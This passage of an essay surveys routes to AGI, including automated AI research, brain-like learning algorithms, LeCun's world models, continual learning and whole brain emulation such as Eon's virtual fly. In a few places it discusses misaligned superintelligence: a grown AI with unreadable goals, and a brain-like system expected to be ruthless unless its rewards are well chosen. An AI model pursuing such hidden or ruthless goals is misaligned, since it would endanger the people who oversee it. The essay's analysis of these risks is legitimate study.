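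Thorstad's most interesting objection is that exponential growth in computing has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasting. So even if machines improved their own hardware or software exponentially, their intelligence might rise only slowly. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Epoch AI's index also rises by roughly equal steps each time computation is multiplied by the same factor, and one more step could add 1% to a company's research productivity or 30%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the same strength for the loop whichever scale they use for capability. The objection is therefore a reason to measure how much each step adds to research productivity, but it doesn't show that the steps add little.

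Thorstad is more convincing when he says that philosophers who defended the hypothesis largely assumed the growth they needed. David Chalmers, for instance, relied on the premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That is close to assuming that the loop has a strength of 1 or more, which the estimates now available don't justify.

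His critique is much weaker against the claim that automated research could lead to AGI. Matching human experts doesn't require a machine orders of magnitude smarter than people, or self-sustaining acceleration. A loop with a strength of 0.56 still speeds up progress while companies keep adding people and chips.

### Too few chips for the experiments

A more specific objection is that AI systems doing research would have to wait for computing power. Ideas about training are hard to judge without testing them, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training. If a company is already using all its chips, most of the ideas from a million AI researchers would have to wait to be tested. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on.

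One reply is that good researchers get more out of each experiment, because they choose better ones, find bugs before a run begins and stop failing runs early. OpenAI's agents are already fairly good at watching training runs for problems. Lifland's estimate implies that if AI reached top human research taste, the same chips would yield four times as much progress as with median taste. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if efficiency tripled, a company could run three times as many experiments of a given kind.

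The rejoinder is that small, cheap experiments may not reveal what works in large models. In research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a strict limit, but a milder one would still slow the loop.

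In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental computing, using past changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive. A little evidence comes from OpenAI's staff, who were asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents. The median respondent chose 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its headcount. They therefore value the agents highly, and seem slightly more reluctant to lose computing than colleagues.

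Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which companies can spend on more chips to improve their models further. Cunningham and colleagues add this slower economic loop to their model. Factories and power stations take years to build, so the loop is unlikely to produce a takeoff as sudden as the one in *AI 2027*. It could still keep automated research going long enough to reach AGI if investors keep paying for the chips.

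## Routes that need a new learning method

All the routes described so far, including the AI research loop, start from language models. Some people who expect AGI think this is the wrong starting point and that someone will have to invent a different way for machines to learn. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expect no such change by 2030, but the people who do expect one rarely give a date.

### The learning system in the brain

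Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed case for this kind of route. He says AGI should be able to, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. He argues that groups of people can do such things, so some algorithm in human brains must make them possible. Byrnes expects engineers to find that algorithm, and calls AGI that uses it "brain-like AGI". In Bostrom's terms, this would be neuromorphic AI, not brain emulation.

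Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts with almost no knowledge and learns over a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate rewards, so pain feels bad, and food feels good to a hungry person. People use what the cortex has learned to predict what different plans would lead to, and choose the plans that seem most rewarding. Experience then changes the connections in the brain.

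*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the brain's algorithm as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero more than those of language models. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being given the rules.

Language models get most of their skill by imitation, in what Byrnes calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Training a model on text where a particular word comes next makes it more likely to write that word in the same context. By contrast, someone who watches a skateboarder learns something about skateboarding, but still has to want to try it and then practise.

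Byrnes illustrates how much imitation contributes with some partly invented figures. Suppose an untrained model has a 10^−50 chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and later reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. Counted in doublings:

pretraining: log₂(10^47) ≈ 156

reinforcement learning: log₂(300) ≈ 8

By this count, imitation accounts for about 95% of the doublings, although the last eight make the model useful. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes still described reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as a "thin layer". But later stages of training now use at least as much computation as pretraining, and Byrnes accepts that enough reinforcement learning could change that assessment.

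### Why the algorithm might be compact

Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method is fairly simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to describe the whole body, so it can't contain much of what an adult knows. The cortex has roughly 100 million similar units, which looks more like one general method repeated many times than a collection of special tools. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

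A general learning algorithm is plausible, but that doesn't mean anyone will find it soon. A description of the transformer, the network design behind language models, fits in a few pages, so the human genome, at 750 megabytes, could encode a far more complicated algorithm. Steven Pinker and many evolutionary psychologists also reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, and think evolution equipped it with specialised modules.

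Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* suggests that the missing ingredient is training signals, which AI researchers have barely explored even though they have largely mastered network designs and learning rules. It argues that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain. If so, engineers may need many such signals more than one clever algorithm.

Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another, and none has led to a useful simulation. He hopes researchers keep failing until somebody knows how to make such a system safe. He forecasts 5 to 25 years, possibly less or more.

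He makes bolder guesses about hardware, that one gaming chip could run a human-level system and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the computation used to train Google's PaLM is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/400 of the rough estimate for a human childhood. These guesses fit his view that copying a brain's activity step by step wastes computation, but they are hard to check without the algorithm. Memory is one reason to doubt that one chip would be enough. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stored one byte, the total would be about 3,000 times what a 32-gigabyte gaming card holds, so nearly all of that storage would have to be unnecessary.

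### Why the change could be sudden

Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until most of the hard problems are solved. He thinks going from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of research. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine to improve its own design first, but this system would not have to, because developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

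Some object that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. In 2025 Byrnes replied that the Riemann hypothesis was also still unproved, despite a $1 million prize. Since then, Anthropic's models have helped to prove it. The proof supports his point that a valuable discovery can go unmade for a long time, but it casts some doubt on his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine.

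Another objection is that new technology usually starts out working badly and improves through many small steps. Byrnes looks for such steps in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he considers a small project that matched GPT-2 for $73, when the original had cost about $43,000. That is a 600-fold saving, which he tentatively splits up as follows:

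6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do. A brain-like system would need little data or hardware, so he expects its development to depend on few slow improvements. He calls this weak evidence, and the recent drop in Anthropic's pretraining loss may count against his conclusion. If better algorithms caused that drop, researchers were still finding large gains nine years after the transformer appeared.

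### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence. His best-known argument is that their errors add up. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they often correct their own mistakes.

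LeCun set out his alternative in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has six parts:

- Perception turns input from cameras and other sensors into an abstract description of the situation.
- The world model predicts how that situation would change after a given action.
- The cost module scores the predictions. Engineers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
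- The actor proposes a series of actions and adjusts them to lower the predicted cost.
- Short-term memory keeps track of past, present and predicted situations.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts for the task at hand.

A robot that had to put a cup on a shelf would try out sequences of movements in its world model, pick the one with the lowest predicted cost, make the first movement, then look again and replan.

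The world model predicts abstract descriptions because many details are unpredictable and don't matter. Predicting every pixel of a video would require predicting how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead converts two parts of a video into lists of numbers and learns to predict one list from the other. If the network gave every scene the same list, its predictions would always be correct but useless, so the training method has to keep the lists varied.

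There is some evidence that this works. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. The tasks were short movements towards a goal shown in a picture. LeCun's paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a large task into smaller ones, the ability most needed to found a company.

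LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised too, and he rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival. In his design, engineers would write safety limits into the intrinsic cost, and the system would choose only plans that respect them. Byrnes replied in 2023 that nobody knows how to write such a cost. Both men expect machines that plan with a learned world model to satisfy built-in drives, but they disagree about whether people could control them.

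### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take no firm position on which method will succeed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, because gradient descent sets the parameters and nobody can read a system's goals from the resulting numbers. Their warning covers any superintelligence built with techniques and understanding remotely like today's. That would include LeCun's design, because training would produce its world model and critic even if engineers wrote the intrinsic cost by hand.

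Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, and it adds little to the account of how to build one. If language models stall, Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the field has found new methods before, but they cannot say what the next one will be or when it will come.

Byrnes thinks the learning method matters more to the danger than some other writers do. He argues that most people who act kindly in online text are not secretly planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them picks up some of their ordinary decency. A brain-like system would get its goals only from its rewards, and he expects it to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to choose those rewards.

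### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack it, so what a user explains in one conversation doesn't carry over to another unless the model can look it up in saved notes.

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that notes are no substitute for continual learning. His example is a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook. The book explains eigenvectors in terms of matrices, and matrices in terms of other unfamiliar ideas. Each time the model produces a token, the text passes through the same fixed layers, and Byrnes doubts that those layers could handle so many new ideas at once. Any notes the model wrote would be just as hard for it to interpret. A student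 would also find the book baffling at first, but her brain would change as she studied.

A commenter on the essay replied that a model can build up understanding through what it writes. For example, it could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and use that explanation to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such explanations well. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as new as linear algebra was to its inventors, since models already know so much. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, so both sides' central claims are guesses.

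Byrnes argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. Agents' longer time horizons weaken this argument somewhat, because it is harder to believe of tasks that take a working week. But those tasks still start from scratch, so they don't test whether an agent is better at its job after six months. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who designs benchmarks to measure this kind of improvement, complains that people discuss how smart agents are and not how much they learn.

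Developers can also update a model's parameters after release. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra parameters for a second model. The second model can then use the information without having the document in its prompt. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means building new understanding on top of old indefinitely. Developers also still need to work out how to turn months of ordinary work into useful training examples and how to keep new training from damaging old abilities.

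### Reliable perception

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times.

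| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some drop is inevitable, and if errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The five models did better than that because their errors cluster on certain questions.

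Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Thinking for longer hardly helped with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

The results don't show that people are more reliable overall. On the questions Kelly and colleagues gave to people, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 tries. However, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and logic, while models did the reverse.

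Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores don't show how well models do in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that such tests should establish what people find easy without considering how models perform. Models also show consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions.

This pattern fits LeCun's view that systems trained mainly on text know too little about the physical world. But present methods are still improving quickly, so it is too early to conclude that reliable perception needs a new learning method. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the 16-try score on vision rose from 31% to 62%.

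### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), he objects that developers can "buy" good performance with large amounts of data, and that this performance reveals little about how well a system would cope with something new.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, shows that models have become very good at picking up small new tasks. But training them still takes far more data than a human needs to learn. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many.

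LeCun argues that this comparison leaves out what children see. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes of visual data a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which is why LeCun wants machines to learn from video. But people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Byrnes would credit the brain's learning algorithm, and Pinker the abilities that evolution built in.

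For many skills, the inefficiency may not matter. A company can train a model once and then run millions of copies, and fields such as programming and law have plenty of written records. The inefficiency matters more where records are scarce, as in a new branch of science or the unwritten habits of one office. There, a model would have to learn from a few experiences and remember what it had learned.

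## Copying a brain in software

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for a new learning method by copying a brain that already has one. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a workshop in Oxford, sets out a roadmap. Their idea is to scan one brain in enough detail that a software model of it behaves essentially as the original does. The copy could found a company or learn linear algebra if the original could.

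Technicians first preserve a dead brain's structure with chemicals, then cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and marks the synapses. People correct the software's mistakes, since one tracing error can attach a branch to the wrong cell. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome.

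A connectome resembles a circuit diagram without the component values. Modellers still have to work out how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how readily each cell fires, and how experience changes both. Electron microscope images show few of the molecules that determine these properties, so much of the information has to come from recordings of living brains. A computer then updates the whole network many times per simulated second. The last step is to connect the network to a simulated body or a robot, so that it has something to sense and control. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this step to take a tiny fraction of the total computing power.

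Copying a brain requires very little theory of intelligence. Engineers have to know how a piece of cortex is wired and how its parts respond to signals, but not why it is organised that way. If they reproduce the parts and rules correctly, the copy should be intelligent, even if nobody understands how. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 article for The Conversation that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". It also requires an enormous amount of measurement, and enough neuroscience to know which measurements matter.

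### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f when the system receives an input I, and which determines the output O:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if both also follow the same internal rule, apart from how their states are labelled. The brain is noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could follow the original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

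Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Schons told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture.

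Building AGI this way wouldn't require a perfect copy of anyone. One of the roadmap's lower levels of success is a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but isn't recognisable as a particular person. Such an emulation could learn any job that people can learn.

### How much detail to copy

Emulating a brain is practical only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which modellers can replace the real processes with simple summaries. An old computer has it. An engineer can emulate one by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because small changes in the currents don't affect the logic. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies can affect the whole flow.

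Nobody knows where that level is. The roadmap gives rough requirements for running a human brain in real time at different levels.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and synapses that change | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of many small parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Chemical concentrations in each part as well | 10^25 | 10^6 |
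| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The consensus at the workshop was that one of the first three levels would probably be enough. The first needs 1,000 times the computation that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, given the right software. The second needs about five times the peak speed of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if the second level is enough, computers should be able to run a human emulation before the middle of the century. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites as a critic, argues that the project is infeasible because an emulation would have to model molecules. The last row of the table suggests Jones would be right if an emulation had to follow every molecule individually.

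### What neuroscientists can map and record

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Most of the saving comes from faster microscopes and from AI that traces the neurons. But the animals neuroscientists study differ so much in size that success with one is weak evidence of success with the next.

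| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny local samples |

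At $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Those figures are optimistic, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish larva's and take more work to check. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the price would have to drop to about 12 cents a neuron. The images of a human brain would also fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes) before compression.

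Recording neural activity is further behind. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it covers more than 90% of the neurons at once. Nobody has made a whole-brain recording that picks out single spikes in any animal. The widest recordings use dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain but typically take only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to separate the spikes. Electrodes are fast enough, but they record at most a few thousand neurons.

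Better funding might not solve this for mammals. Researchers can store a dead brain for as long as it takes to scan it, but they have to record a living brain without killing it, and light and electrodes can reach only part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then using those rules to predict what neurons do in a larger brain that nobody can record in full.

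Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for simple models. Simulating a mouse brain takes around 10^14 operations per second, which one modern AI chip can manage. It also takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the largest chips have 288 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over four to seven of them. Each simulated spike may then have to reach neurons stored on another chip, and the connections between chips become the bottleneck. If human neurons needed as much memory as mouse neurons, simulating a human brain would take between 4,500 and 9,000 chips, far fewer than AI companies already own.

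### What forty years of the worm suggest

The worm C. elegans is the best test of how much an emulation can reproduce from a wiring map. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. The volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011, and the simulated worm can crawl. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the animal's zigzag movement towards a target. But no emulation yet does everything a worm does, including learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

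Part of the reason is that the map leaves out some signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring, because a neuron also releases chemicals that drift to cells it isn't connected to. The worm has more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, one class of these chemicals, about as many as it has neurons.

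This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a connectome will be enough, but it is less of a problem for emulation in general, because Randi's team measured the missing signals and a model can include them. The worm is also hard to study because it squirms and its tiny neurons are difficult to record. Still, it shows that getting from a complete map to a working copy can take more than a generation of research, even with only 300 neurons.

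### The fly in the sandpit

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across a sandpit towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and the posts reached millions of people.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon connected brain and body models that other researchers had already published. The main brain model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The two exchange information every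 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the sandpit, such as a taste of sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how the activity spreads through the wiring.
3. Software reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. The body carries out the commands, and its movement changes what the fly senses next.

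The brain model produces commands like "forward" or "turn left", and a separate controller, trained beforehand to imitate walking flies, moves the legs. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. The company also says it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the activity in the visual system is "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

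The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports over 125,000 neurons, while Eon's own account reports about 140,000. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but the technical account omits that figure, and a reporter for The Verge could not make sense of it in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The 95% in other reports, such as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, refers to Shiu's earlier brain model, which had no body. So neither percentage shows how closely the fly in the video resembles a real one.

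Neuroscientists mostly objected to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the whole brain model and told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them. Though the Carboncopies Foundation promotes brain emulation, its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with walking already built in can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, hiding the brain model's mistakes.

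Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues made the same point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe et al., 2026). They connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, sending signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning had happened in the artificial network, and Brunton's team thinks a randomly wired brain would have done just as well.

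The experiment differs somewhat from Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its pieces, whereas Eon describes using existing controllers with slight changes and setting the links by hand. But the experiment still shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. A better test would be whether the fly behaves any worse when its wiring is scrambled. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the company's fly "is not a full blown copy".

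The brain model is more impressive than the video. When Shiu's team activated its sugar-sensing neurons in 2024, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Its simulated neurons are very simple, and it uses hardly any information beyond the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits. This is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about quick, built-in reactions. It is weaker evidence about learning, which an AGI would need, and about hunger and mood. The model leaves out most of what is involved in these.

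A map of the missing nerve cord is now available. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google produced with the Janelia research campus and other partners. It has over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier map, and over 125 million connections. Researchers can now trace a path from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that move the legs. Google's team has also released early data that combine wiring and brain activity from the same zebrafish larva, the kind of data modellers have lacked most.

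Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers 0.2% of its neurons. Current mapping projects aim to cover 2% to 3%.

### Human values and the neuromorphic detour

Writers on AI risk have been interested in emulation partly because it might be safer than other kinds of AGI. A faithful copy of a kind person should also be kind, without anyone having to work out how to program kindness.

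Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with neuromorphic AGI and with de novo AGI, which is designed from the ground up, usually as an extension of machine learning. Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AGI is the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than de novo AGI, and so harder to give chosen values, but not similar enough to a human to have human values already. Eth draws a J-shaped curve in which safety falls as an AGI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches an exact copy.

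The argument that neuromorphic AGI would be more dangerous than de novo AGI looks weaker than it did in 2017. Bostrom and Eth thought of de novo AGI as comparatively tidy, but gradient descent has produced language models that are about as messy as any neuromorphic system. Byrnes also considers brain-like AGI more dangerous than language models, but his reason is that it would not learn by imitating people.

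Bostrom and Eth disagree about whether emulation should come before de novo AGI. Bostrom argued that de novo AGI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so people will have to get through its arrival either way. If emulations come first, there are two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that emulations would make the second transition safer, because they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than people, and a team of copies of clever, ethical people would be well placed to work on AI safety.

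Some invented figures show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose de novo AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if ordinary people build it, and the arrival of emulations carries a risk of 10%. With emulations first, the total risk is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)

where r is the risk from de novo AGI once emulations are helping. The total is below 30% only if r is below about 22%. The emulations would therefore have to remove more than a quarter of the later risk just to make up for the risk they brought.

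They might not be the right people for it, either. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, since the public would argue about whom to copy. The economist Robin Hanson instead describes a future, in *The Age of Em*, where employers make most of the copies and choose the most profitable workers. Hanson expects those workers to be smart, careful and law-abiding, which would help. But they would also live in a far more competitive economy, where Eth concedes that companies might treat safety as a luxury.

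Bostrom's other objection is that an attempt to reach the safest kind of AGI could produce the most dangerous kind, because he expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI first. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had listed neuromorphic engineering among the benefits of emulation research.

The field's current methods make this worry more plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use small animals to find out which biological details matter and which ones a model can leave out. Someone who wanted to use the brain's principles without copying a brain would need the same information. In September 2026, Google's researchers also helped publish a study of the elephantnose fish that combined part of its connectome with other data to explain how a circuit in the hindbrain learns. A similar discovery about the human cortex could provide the missing knowledge needed to build Byrnes's brain-like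 AGI.

Forty years after the first connectome (a map of the wiring in a nervous system), the leading AI models of 2026 show no obvious influence from such maps. Extracting a useful algorithm from a brain may take much more than a wiring map, and theories of the cortex still contradict one another.

Eth proposes speeding up the technology that emulation needs most, nanoscale probes. He thinks much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, so researchers will need probes that can record it in living tissue on a large scale. On this view, better probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AGI. But they would also be excellent tools for discovering how the brain learns, so they could just as easily speed up neuromorphic AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to avoid the need for complete recordings by labelling molecules in dead tissue and inferring what the cells did.

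### Whether emulation could still come first

Hanson expected emulation to win the race easily. *The Age of Em* predicts that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which would leave a substantial era in which emulations do most of the work. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield at past rates of progress. Taking three centuries, and an economy that doubles every 15 years, he calculated:

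300 / 15 = 20 doublings

If emulations arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. These would take ten months if an economy of fast-thinking emulations doubled every month. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience this ten-month era as more than 800 years.

The estimate of two to four centuries has not held up. AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a working week, and Anthropic's models have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while no one has yet emulated a worm's brain. Another of Hanson's arguments has held up better. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he says that brains are unusually well integrated whereas ordinary software relies on separate modules, so each might remain better at some jobs for a long time. Emulations could therefore have a role even if they arrived second.

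According to the Allen Institute, scientists estimate that full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and a human emulation is probably a few decades away. On the roadmap, a mouse and then a larger mammal come between the fly and the human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, whereas Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

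Emulation could arrive suddenly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares it to stealing a finished technology. A thief who is slowly getting better at picking locks gets nothing until the lock opens, and then gets the whole technology. Likewise, a human emulation might be useless until a slight improvement lets it do any job. Animal emulations would give some warning, though, because the same methods would have to work on a mouse first.

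AI could also speed up the neuroscience. It already does most of the neuron tracing, and the newest methods have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. But AI that only traces neurons can't overcome the limits on recording a living brain. An AI that could design the experiments, invent the instruments and work out the missing rules would itself be close to AGI, and in that case machine learning would have led to AGI before brain emulation did.

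Emulation will probably come first only if machine learning stalls for decades while neuroscience keeps its funding. It would then be a valuable fallback, because it doesn't depend on anybody discovering how intelligence works. If machine learning doesn't stall, emulation research is more likely to affect the route to AGI by revealing something about how brains learn, which is the outcome Bostrom feared.

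## Connecting brains to computers

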